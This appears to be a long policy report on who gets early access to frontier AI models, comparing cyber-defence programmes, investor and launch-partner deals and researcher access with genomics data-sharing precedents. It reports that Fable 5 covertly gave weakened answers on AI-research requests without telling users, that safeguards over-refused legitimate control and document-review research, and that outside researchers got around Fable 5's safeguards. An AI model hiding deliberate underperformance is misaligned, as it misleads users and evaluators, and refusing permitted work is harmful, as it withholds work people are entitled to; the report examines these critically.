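OpenAI takes the same approach to biology with GPT-Rosalind, which it reserves for vetted users. Approval in one field needn't carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber programme, for instance, keeps the biology safeguards in place in every tier. The reasons for early access also differ. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but human biology can't be fixed that way, so early access to a biology model mostly gives users a research tool rather than a head start on attackers. Vetting these users mainly means checking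 whether the laboratory is genuine and what it plans to do, which geneticists have been doing for years.

### How a data access committee decides

A data access committee is the group that approves or refuses requests for controlled genetic data. A typical decision has five steps:

1. A researcher asks for a particular dataset and describes the study.
2. An official at the researcher's institution signs the request, which makes the institution responsible for keeping the terms.
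3. The committee checks that the researcher and the institution are genuine.
4. It compares the study with the permitted uses of the data, which usually depend on what the participants agreed to. If they agreed only to research on diabetes, a study of intelligence should fail here.
5. The committee grants access until a set date, normally a year later at NIH, and the researcher must then renew it or stop.

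These checks can fail. *Navigating data sharing in research*, by Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, cites a US study of adolescent brain development whose data allegedly went to people who misused them for research on race. They also note that ethics boards typically don't keep reviewing projects once the data have no names attached. A committee may therefore not learn that an application it approved was misleading until the results appear.

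| Step | Data access committee | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | One study | The team's security work in general |
| Institution signs | Yes | An account owner or administrator applies and accepts the terms; individuals can apply alone for Defense |
| Applicant is genuine | Researcher and institution | Photo ID or business registration, plus a professional record for Red Team |
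| Use is permitted | Compared with participants' consent | Compared with the tier's permitted work |
| Expiry | Usually one year | No stated date |

Anthropic is stricter than a typical committee about identity and security. It is also much faster, at least for the Defense tier, where it aims to answer in two days, while many geneticists have waited months for a committee's answer.

Access to Mythos is less tightly limited by purpose and duration than access to genetic data. A geneticist gets data for one study, whereas an approved security team can use Mythos for anything its tier allows. Access keys for the Defense tier must expire within seven days, but the approval itself has no stated end. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation, but a team can change without committing one, for example if the company gets new owners or its three most experienced testers leave. An annual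 renewal would be an easy way to catch such changes.

Permission from the owner of the system under test is the nearest equivalent of a patient's consent. In-house and government teams in the Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic takes their word for this, much as a data access committee relies on the researcher's description of the study.

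OpenAI also checks identity and intended use. Unlike committees in genetics, it asks about the wider ecosystem too. Those committees decide whether a study is allowed and don't rank applicants by how much good they could do. Ranking makes more sense for a large model, because each additional user takes up computing power that the developer could give to someone else, whereas any number of people can copy a dataset.

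### The argument for a head start

Many organisations run the same software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist in Peru with no connection to Glasswing is safer once the update installs. Giving a powerful model to the few hundred organisations that maintain the most widely used code could protect billions of people without giving the model to criminals.

Defenders' head start is temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If Anthropic was right, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

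To benefit, partners have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get people to install it, all before an attacker finds the same flaw. Early examples were encouraging. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic announced them.

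### What partners found and fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical severity.

The figure for partners comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That seems optimistic, since partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer. These are also counts of flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed, and an unfixed flaw is still dangerous.

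The best public evidence on fixes comes from a critic. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, follows the ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these totals:

| Date | Findings | Made public | Fixed | Withdrawn | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 | 245 | 2 |
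| 2 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 | 419 | 1,670 |
| Change | +11,813 | +4,613 | +15 | +174 | +1,668 |

Over those 55 days Anthropic added about 215 findings a day, while the ledger gained one fix roughly every four days.

Some coverage makes Glasswing's record on fixes sound worse than it is. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents 217 as the project's total, but that figure counts only the fixes in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger is incomplete, with 37,966 entries against the 129,000 findings the partners reported. If Apple finds and fixes a flaw in its own software, the fix may never appear there. The ledger also lags because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. VulnCheck itself counted 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities attributable to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes.

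VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of those 442, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That's possible, but the number would also be low if the head start had worked.

The jump in duplicates is more worrying. Some of it may come from Anthropic tidying its records, but a duplicate generally means that somebody else found the same flaw. If other researchers can find a flaw while a report on it waits for attention, attackers can too.

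There is also some doubt about the quality of the findings. According to Anthropic's ledger, 94.2% turn out to be real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. One project is a small sample, and VulnCheck says the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers than Anthropic's earlier process did. Still, a volunteer who has to read about three bad reports for each minor flaw may stop reading them.

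Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company had already announced $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers, and it now offered on-site engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. This seems like the right response, because too few people can check reports and write fixes. Writing fixes may not even require a restricted model. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. For software that everyone shares, paying maintainers would probably do more good now than admitting another hundred partners.

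### Power over security firms

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview in April, and many of their competitors didn't. A security firm with the model can find more flaws for its customers, and can tell prospective customers that its rivals don't have it. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" for this reason.

Firms already advertise that Anthropic has approved them. Elisity, which sells software for dividing a company's network into sealed-off zones, describes itself as the first vendor of its kind to announce a place in Anthropic's verification programme. Such advertising does little harm when any qualified competitor can also get in. It was a bigger problem in the spring, when a firm that Anthropic had left out couldn't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or the lack of a good contact at Anthropic.

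The October rules partly fix this. A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can qualify by providing evidence that a competent small business could manage: a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report.

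But the rules also give Anthropic control over what security firms may sell using its restricted models. Firms can apply to offer finished work done by their own staff, or a defensive product whose customers never see the model's raw output. They can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches, so it is deciding what some of its competitors may sell. It has a real safety reason for these limits, because it doesn't know the firms' customers. At present, a rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. If an outside body heard appeals, it would be easier to believe that safety was Anthropic's only reason.

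### Small operators and poorer countries

In its account of the June expansion, Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first round, which supports the complaint that the round had gaps. Most people would put water and hospitals near the top of a list of things to protect, but those sectors waited two months for the expansion.

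The usual reply that fixes in shared software reach everyone holds better for self-updating operating systems than for the twenty-year-old control equipment at a rural water company. The company may have to shut down a pump to install a patch, if the manufacturer still makes patches at all. It needs an engineer at least as much as it needs a model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services around the world, which at least addresses the right problem. The programme began in September, so it is early to judge how much of the money will reach small operators.

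Poorer countries wait longer for access. Leicht's *Cut Off* argues that this may not change, because three constraints reinforce one another: developers worry about misuse and about rivals copying a model by training on its answers, computing power is scarce, and the US government may use access as leverage in other disputes. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so Microsoft had good reason to sell Windows in as many countries as possible. An AI company that is short of chips has much less reason to enter a small market.

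The record so far fits this fairly well. Glasswing's partners came from more than 15 countries by June, but the foreign governments and institutions known to have access to either company's programme are mostly NATO, its members' agencies and Ukraine. Leicht suggests that other countries offer cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. That might work for Norway or the Gulf states, but it's not much use to a country that doesn't have enough electricity for its own needs.

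RUSI expects many of those left out to turn to open-weight models, often Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If open models are only some months behind, countries without access can get by while they wait. But attackers might get comparable tools in the same months, which would leave those countries without a head start on their defences.

### Large customers

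A threshold of 100 million people favours big companies by design, which is reasonable because a flaw in a widely used product does more damage. But the organisations with the most users are often also the developer's best customers.

Cost also favors large organizations. At the April prices, a scan in which the model reads a billion tokens and writes 100 million would cost $37,500. That would be a negligible expense for JPMorganChase but a significant one for a town's water department, or for many smaller firms that also have to pay for background checks, managed devices and certified testers before they can apply for the higher tiers.

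Developers could reserve some places and credits for organisations below a certain size, and publish how many went to each group. They could still give priority to the most important software, and everyone else could see how many places and credits were left.

### Five questions for public rules

Aspen Digital published a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on the rules for reporting software flaws. Before those rules existed, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies sometimes denied the flaws or threatened the researchers. The rules gave companies time to fix flaws and gave researchers some legal protection. The proposal would similarly make the early access process public while keeping the technical details private. Its authors all work at Comcast, a communications company that would probably qualify for early access under the proposed rules, but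 the questions it raises are still useful.

The table shows scores for Anthropic's October programme and OpenAI's Daybreak on the five questions. A clear public answer that meets the proposal's standard gets 2 points, a partial answer gets 1, and a missing or purely private arrangement gets 0.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | 2: detailed evidence for each tier | 1: names the factors, but leaves wide discretion |
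| What must participants do? | 1: security duties, but no published duty to share findings | 1: security duties and authorised work only |
| How does access widen over time? | 1: tiers, but no timetable or trigger for wider release | 1: tiers, but no fixed length for a priority window |
| Who coordinates? | 0: Anthropic, with the US government for one tier | 0: OpenAI |
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | 1: published prohibitions, with penalties at Anthropic's discretion | 1: published policies, with penalties at OpenAI's discretion |
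| Total | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The one-point difference doesn't mean much. Anthropic's own programme would have scored at most 1 on eligibility in April, so it has improved by at least one point since then.

Both companies do worst on coordination, and neither can fix that alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI admit the same forty banks and overlook the same railway signalling company, each programme can look sensible while the railway stays exposed. Aspen Digital suggests using existing US bodies that bring companies and agencies together by sector. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent organisation might be the right place for this work in the medium term. Such a body could start by comparing the two partner lists and looking for industries missing from both.

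## Early access for paying and investing partners

Some users get early access to a new model because they fund the developer, sell its models or build products on them. Genomics companies have sold similar early access to their data since 1993. The Bermuda rule against privileged centres applied to the public project, so private firms could still charge for early access to their own data. Many of these firms' prices and dates are now public, so readers can compare what buyers got with what everyone else got later.

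### Human Genome Sciences and TIGR

In 1992 the biologist Craig Venter left NIH to found The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a non-profit laboratory. Its backers also set up a company, Human Genome Sciences (HGS), to fund the work and develop products from it. Both organisations read short fragments of active genes in bulk, which let researchers find genes without sequencing all the DNA around them.

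Human Genome Sciences (HGS) sold the drug company SmithKline Beecham three years of exclusive access to its database for $125 million plus royalties, according to Eisenberg's *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (1996). Other companies had no access. Academics could search parts of the database, but to see HGS's unpublished sequences, they had to grant the company an exclusive licence to develop any resulting product. A database manager could record and monitor their searches.

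TIGR's own data was less restricted. BioWorld reported in 1995 that researchers at universities and government laboratories could use about 90% of it without restriction. To use the rest, they had to give HGS and SmithKline the first chance to negotiate a licence. The National Research Council's *Case Studies* (1997) reports that TIGR and HGS would release the original sequences, completed by April 1994, without restrictions after 1 April 1997, but HGS's much larger database stayed closed.

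Hoke's *Misguided Expectations?* reported that excluding industry scientists angered Merck, a competing drug company, which responded by sponsoring a largely duplicate project. Merck paid Washington University less than $10 million to sequence gene fragments and release them publicly, usually within 48 hours. It funded this through a non-profit unit, so it had to show that it had no privileged access, according to Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones's *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (2017). By September 1995 the main public database held fragments of 34,600 genes, compared with 30,000 in TIGR's.

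So SmithKline mostly paid for data that would have existed anyway, though perhaps later. NIH had not continued Venter's large-scale sequencing after he left, and Merck might never have paid for a public version if HGS had given it access.

SmithKline's exclusive access ended in 1996, when it and HGS admitted four more drug companies for at least $140 million. Eisenberg (1996) wrote in Human Genome News that SmithKline appeared to have made its money back before selling a single product. That depends on how the two companies split the payments, since SmithKline would have needed 89% of $140 million to recover its $125 million. Companies could evidently pay for sequencing without exclusive deals, since a third company, Incyte, sold ten drug companies non-exclusive access to its own database for a reported total of more than $160 million.

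### Celera

Celera Genomics, another company led by Venter, began sequencing the human genome in 1999 in competition with the public project. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for its data, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory, according to Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010). Times Higher Education reported that academic subscriptions required at least ten users at $15,000 each a year for three years, or $450,000 in total.

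Celera published its genome in the journal Science in February 2001 and offered some free access to the data. Academics could download up to a million DNA letters a week. They had to register and agree not to pass the data to competing databases, according to California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*. Privately funded users had to sign an agreement not to redistribute the data or commercialise their results.

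Downloading the whole genome at a million letters a week would have taken about 56 years. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute called the deal "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology" (Smaglik, 2000). Researchers could get the entire genome on a free DVD if they accepted the limits on commercial use and redistribution.

Celera's contracts protected a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, which everyone expected to happen by 2003. The drug companies paid anyway because, Venter said, "They didn't want to wait for it."

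Williams studied how this affected later research, using 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes and 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

That comparison could mislead, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less important ones. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, apparently without favouring the more important ones. The genes that stayed private for the extra year seem to have permanently missed about a year of research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.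 Academics were free to publish, so much of the reduction probably came from having to negotiate with Celera before selling anything based on its genes.

The data Celera's subscribers paid for would eventually have existed anyway. But the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If competition caused that change, everyone got the data up to two years sooner, a benefit Williams's estimate doesn't include. Celera ended its subscriptions in 2005 and released 30 billion letters of human, mouse and rat sequence, much of which was already in public databases, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*.

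### UK Biobank and FinnGen

UK Biobank is a charity that holds samples and health records from half a million volunteers. Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson each paid £25 million towards sequencing the volunteers' whole genomes. The British government and the Wellcome Trust also contributed to the £200 million programme. According to the Sanger Institute's *World’s largest genetic project opens the door to new era*, the companies had exclusive access to the finished data for nine months from February 2023. On 30 November, UK Biobank opened the data to approved researchers worldwide.

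The public waited more than nine months for the data. The laboratories sequenced the last genome in early 2022, and checking the data took about another year. In 2019, BioPharma Dive reported that the companies' second and final exclusive period would begin in early 2022.

This bargain probably created data that nobody else would have paid for at the time. The samples already existed, but the companies supplied about half the money and got no lasting control over the data.

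FinnGen combines the DNA of more than 500,000 Finns with their national health records. Seven drug companies initially supplied about two-thirds of the money and a Finnish government fund supplied the rest, according to the Center for Genomics and Personalized Medicine's *FinnGen*. When GSK and Sanofi joined in 2018, they had to make all the payments they had missed. The rule was sensible because a company could otherwise have waited to see whether the project worked and then bought the same privilege for less.

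FinnGen's partners have exclusive use of its results for a year, according to its *Public data releases*. After that, anyone can download the summary statistics, which show how strongly each genetic variant is associated with each disease. FinnGen doesn't release data on individuals, but researchers can apply to Finnish authorities and biobanks for it. The partners can analyse individual data on a secure system, so part of their advantage is permanent.

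The one-year limit has also slipped. The dates in FinnGen's *Access results* show that at least seven of the eleven main releases from January 2020 to November 2024 reached the public more than a year after they reached partners. The sixth data release took roughly 16 to 19 months. (FinnGen gives only the quarter in which partners got most releases.)

| Arrangement | Main payers | Exclusive period | What became public | Would the data have existed anyway? |
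|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGS and TIGR | SmithKline Beecham | 3 years | The original sequences, but not HGS's larger database | Mostly, perhaps later |
| Celera | Drug companies and universities | Up to 2 years | The public project's version by 2003, Celera's in 2005 | Yes, perhaps later |
| UK Biobank genomes | Four drug companies, the government and Wellcome | 9 months | Individual data, for approved researchers | Probably not for some years |
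| FinnGen | Drug companies and the Finnish state | 1 year, often exceeded | Summary results | Probably not at that scale |

### Investors and cloud companies

Microsoft has had the best-known investor's rights in AI. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and by June 2026 had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to a Chinese business report by 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. One early benefit was access to GPT-4 before its announcement. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and when OpenAI announced GPT-4 five weeks later, Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on an early version of the model.

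Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 under a deal the companies announced in October 2025. In April 2026, they revised their agreement to let OpenAI offer its models and products on other companies' platforms. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, but OpenAI's products would still launch first on Microsoft's Azure cloud unless Microsoft could not support them. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described a further revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access.

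Launching models first on Azure may now give its customers very little advantage. Amazon's cloud carried the GPT-5.6 Sol preview in June, so customers of a competing cloud already had access during the priority window.

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Microsoft also competes with OpenAI, and released seven models of its own in June. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, says the revised agreement gave Microsoft the freedom to compete directly.

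Amazon has stakes in both leading developers and also builds its own models. In February 2026 it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. In April it added $5 billion to the $8 billion it had already invested in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. A company in this position could learn about a new model as an investor, distributor or competitor, and a contract that limits one of these roles may not cover the others.

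### Launch partners

Launch partners such as the language-learning company Duolingo and the education non-profit Khan Academy had products using GPT-4 to show on the day OpenAI announced it. Partners need early access to prepare such products because a new model can behave differently from the old one even when it is better. Instructions that worked with the old model may fail, answers may get longer and more expensive, and a tool that used to run in two seconds may take ten.

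The developer gets feedback from people using the model for real work, and usually some praise for its launch announcement. The praise is weak evidence about the model, because a company that wants early access next time has a reason to be generous in public, and the developer chooses which comments to publish. The private feedback may be much more critical and therefore more useful.

### Windsurf loses Claude

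The coding tool Windsurf relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In spring 2025, news reports said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Windsurf's competitor Cursor could offer it immediately, but Windsurf got no direct access. In June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

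Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. These reasons are understandable, but Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, which it made generally available the same day as Sonnet 4.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan, and Cognition bought what was left of the company. Claude was back in Windsurf within days, but the planned takeover had left Windsurf's customers without good access to it for weeks.

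Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that August, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception is worth copying because a commercial dispute could otherwise end useful safety work.

### What a few weeks are worth

Celera's prices give a rough idea of what companies will pay for early access. A drug company that paid for two years of access before the public data were complete spent $10 million to $30 million, or about $0.4 million to $1.25 million a month. Part of that paid for software and other data, so the lead alone was worth less.

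An AI model is superseded much sooner than a genome dataset, which can be useful for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's newest available model for 69 days before Astra succeeded it, and partners had priority access for 13 of those days (19%). If OpenAI had used a nine-month window like UK Biobank's, two newer models would have come out before the public got Sol.

A short lead can still have lasting effects. Suppose a coding tool wins 10,000 subscribers because it has the best model two weeks before its competitors. If 5% of them leave each month, about 5,400 will still be subscribed after a year, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. A trading firm could also keep any money it made during a two-week lead. If the same companies get early access every time, they renew their lead every few months, and it becomes permanent.

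This gives a supplier that competes with its customers several ways to misuse the queue. It can build its own product around a model months before anyone else has it. It can delay a competitor by a week and blame a shortage of computing power, which outsiders can't easily check. It may also learn from customers' use which products are worth copying. Drug companies seem to have had a similar worry in the 1990s. Many users anonymously downloaded Merck's entire public database every day. Eisenberg thought this would appeal to companies that didn't want to leave a record of their searches. An AI customer can't hide its use this way when a model runs only on the supplier's computers.

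Competition limits this behaviour. Anthropic loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, and Windsurf could still offer models from Google and OpenAI. The danger is greatest when one developer is well ahead, or when a customer has built so much around one model that switching would take longer than the delay.

### Competition law

US companies can generally choose their customers. Under the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*, even a monopolist rarely has to help its competitors. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a large ski company ended a long-standing joint ticket with a smaller rival, apparently at a cost to itself. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf looks a little similar, because Anthropic also stopped supplying an existing customer. But Anthropic had plausible business reasons and strong competitors, so Windsurf would probably have lost an antitrust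 suit.

EU law puts more duties on dominant companies. In 2024 the EU's top court upheld a fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. A customer could make a similar complaint about a developer that gave its own coding tool each model first, but would have to prove that the developer was dominant. Dominance is difficult to prove when several companies sell comparable models and the best one changes every few months, and the models in the complaint would be obsolete by the time a regulator had defined the market.

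Regulators can also examine the investments themselves. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. Two months earlier, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had warned that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. This concern seems more practical, because a regulator could require a cloud company to separate staff who see an unreleased model from those who build a competing one, without deciding who should get the model first.

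### Do partners earn their place?

Defenders of preferential access usually argue that partners provide money, testing and feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have trained their models without outside capital and computing power. But their investors get shares, whereas the drug companies in UK Biobank got no ownership of the data and were mainly paying for a nine-month lead. Microsoft said in October 2025 that its OpenAI investment had returned about ten times its cost, and Amazon reported $53.4 billion in non-operating income before tax for the second quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Developers that offer returns like these probably don't need to offer early access as well. The argument for early access was stronger in 2019, when Microsoft took a much bigger risk.

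The need for testing justifies early access better for some partners than for others. Launch partners can find faults that a developer's own tests miss, and everyone benefits if the developer fixes them before release. A partner that only prepares its own product contributes much less. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June shutdown, though only after the public launch.

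### A test from genomics

The better genomics arrangements suggest that paid priority is acceptable when it has an end date, its terms are public, and the money funds something that others later share. UK Biobank meets all three conditions. FinnGen largely does too, and because it publishes its dates, outsiders can see when it runs late. Celera did badly on the third condition because the public project was about to produce the same data.

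Microsoft's agreement ends in 2032, but that is many model generations away. Outsiders need to know how long Microsoft has each model before its competitors do. Microsoft's money helped produce models that the public can use, so the agreement meets the last condition better than most. It would not if OpenAI kept its best models for partners indefinitely.

Most launch partnerships currently disclose too little. The public usually learns who some of the partners were on launch day, but not when they got the model or what they gave in return. A developer could fix much of this by limiting early access to a fixed maximum, such as two weeks, and publishing the list of partners at launch. Partners could publish some of the tasks the model failed. A trading firm would understandably refuse to publish its tests, but it could then wait for the public release like its competitors.

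## Access for independent researchers

Independent researchers, such as academics and staff of small non-profits, rarely have money to invest in a developer or a product to launch with it. They want new models for two reasons that people often confuse. Some want to study a model, for example to find out whether it lies under pressure, and may need to examine its internal workings or switch off its safeguards. Others want to use it as a tool, perhaps to write code for an experiment on a different model, and mostly need the best model available, plenty of computing time and few refusals.

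### Using new models for safety research

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) argues that safety groups should make access to the best models a priority. Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best ones inside the leading companies. If AI does more and more of the research, this lag would make outside safety groups much slower than company staff, even if they had plenty of money.

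Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast. In the table, uplift is how many times faster AI makes software research, and the insiders' advantage is their uplift divided by the outsiders' uplift.

| Date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3 months behind | Insiders' advantage | Outsiders' uplift, 6 months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
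| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (a guess) | 1.4 | 1.5 (a guess) | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

A 1.4-fold advantage is modest, roughly like a ten-person team losing three people. A 20-fold advantage would make most outside work pointless, except on topics the companies ignored.

The argument depends on the forecast that uplift will double faster over time, which is the only reason the gap in the table widens. If uplift doubled every six months throughout, a three-month lag would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor of about 1.4. Anyone who doubts the forecast acceleration therefore has little reason to accept the later rows. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because AI speeds up much of the outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

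Nardo lists five possible causes of a gap, starting with the one likely to be most severe:

1. Developers never release their best models, or release them only to a few partners.
2. Developers release them months after their own staff get them.
3. The public versions refuse requests that the internal versions accept.
4. Outsiders can't afford enough use, or run into usage limits.
5. Outsiders can't fine-tune the models for their own tasks.

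Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that mid-2026 models would be the last generation on general sale. A commenter thought even that was too high, since AI companies need better products to keep revenue growing. So far the commenter looks right, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both put stronger models on general sale since July. But Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in September, and safety researchers aren't an obvious fit for programmes designed around cyber defence.

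Another commenter agreed with Nardo and gave company employees a selfish reason to care. The commenter argued that only one company can be in the lead, so most people doing safety work at the critical time will be outside it, including many who now work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The commenter thought access to study models was about equally important, and expected that companies will increasingly want systems secure even against their own employees, which should make it easier to let outsiders fine-tune models safely.

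### When safeguards block AI research

Nardo had seen no complaints from outside safety researchers and so didn't expect refusals to matter much, but several complaints soon appeared in the comments. One researcher said cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for work on AI control, which tries to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm, even with the weaker Opus 4.8. Another, from the strategy research group Forethought, said Fable 5 often blocked work that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. A third had trouble with research on toy models, but the blocks were evidently inconsistent, since someone else had used about two million tokens on small-model research without a refusal.

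At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, and it did not tell the user, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). This safeguard was worse for researchers than a refusal. After a day of protests, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But AI researchers are a small share of users, and if they accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits could have affected 30% of their requests. A team measuring how well Fable does AI research might have recorded a weakened answer as the best the model could do. One LessWrong commenter stopped using Fable for such work because they feared this would happen.

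Anthropic defended the limits by saying they avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. Another argument for limiting help with AI research is that faster progress leaves less time to make the models safe. But Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic kept its top model for its own frontier research, which increases its lead. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had expected a restriction eventually. He wanted Anthropic to set up a programme giving academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards once it had checked who they were.

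That request seems reasonable, because Anthropic already does something similar for cyber defenders. In July a commenter who listed the cyber programmes couldn't recall any equivalent for AI research. Even established evaluators had uneven access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for its pre-release tests, but Apollo did not have a version of Fable without the AI-research restrictions. As Nardo pointed out, permission to test a model doesn't necessarily include permission to use it for one's own research.

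### What each kind of study needs

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access outside researchers need by reviewing the kinds of access used in earlier studies and interviewing AI researchers. They found that lack of access often limits research and that needs vary greatly between fields. They recommended a "research API", a connection to a company's models that offers more access than the ordinary customer version but does not hand over the weights.

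Kembery and colleagues' taxonomy includes four styles of access, which they treat as provisional because future models may allow others. The examples and the last column in the table below show how the four styles apply to safety research now.

| Style | Example of a study | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: send prompts and read the answers | How often does the model deceive users? | Any public model, sometimes with free credits |
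| Fine-tuning: train the model on chosen examples | Do its refusals survive further training? | Open-weight models and some older or smaller closed ones |
| Inspecting: read its internal workings | Does it represent a statement as false while asserting it? | Mostly open-weight models |
| Modifying: change its internal workings | Does removing that representation stop the deception? | Mostly open-weight models |

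Google DeepMind has helped most with the last two rows. It releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models and a set of tools, Gemma Scope, for examining what happens inside them. These are very useful for developing methods, but a method that works on Gemma may fail on a much larger Gemini model, and outsiders usually can't check whether it does.

Access has become harder in one respect since 2023. LessWrong commenters recalled that OpenAI used to give outsiders fairly free access to GPT-4's base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. One commenter thought access to any unreleased model might now need government approval.

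Researchers have also gained access to aggregate data on how people use a model, which falls outside the four styles. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations.

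This protected users' privacy but made errors hard to find, because nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to practise on a public dataset of more casual conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic is now inviting other researchers to register their interest.

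### OpenAI's Early Access Terms

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to use its next models, including o3-mini, before release. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, so anyone admitted after the deadline had at most three weeks of early access to it.

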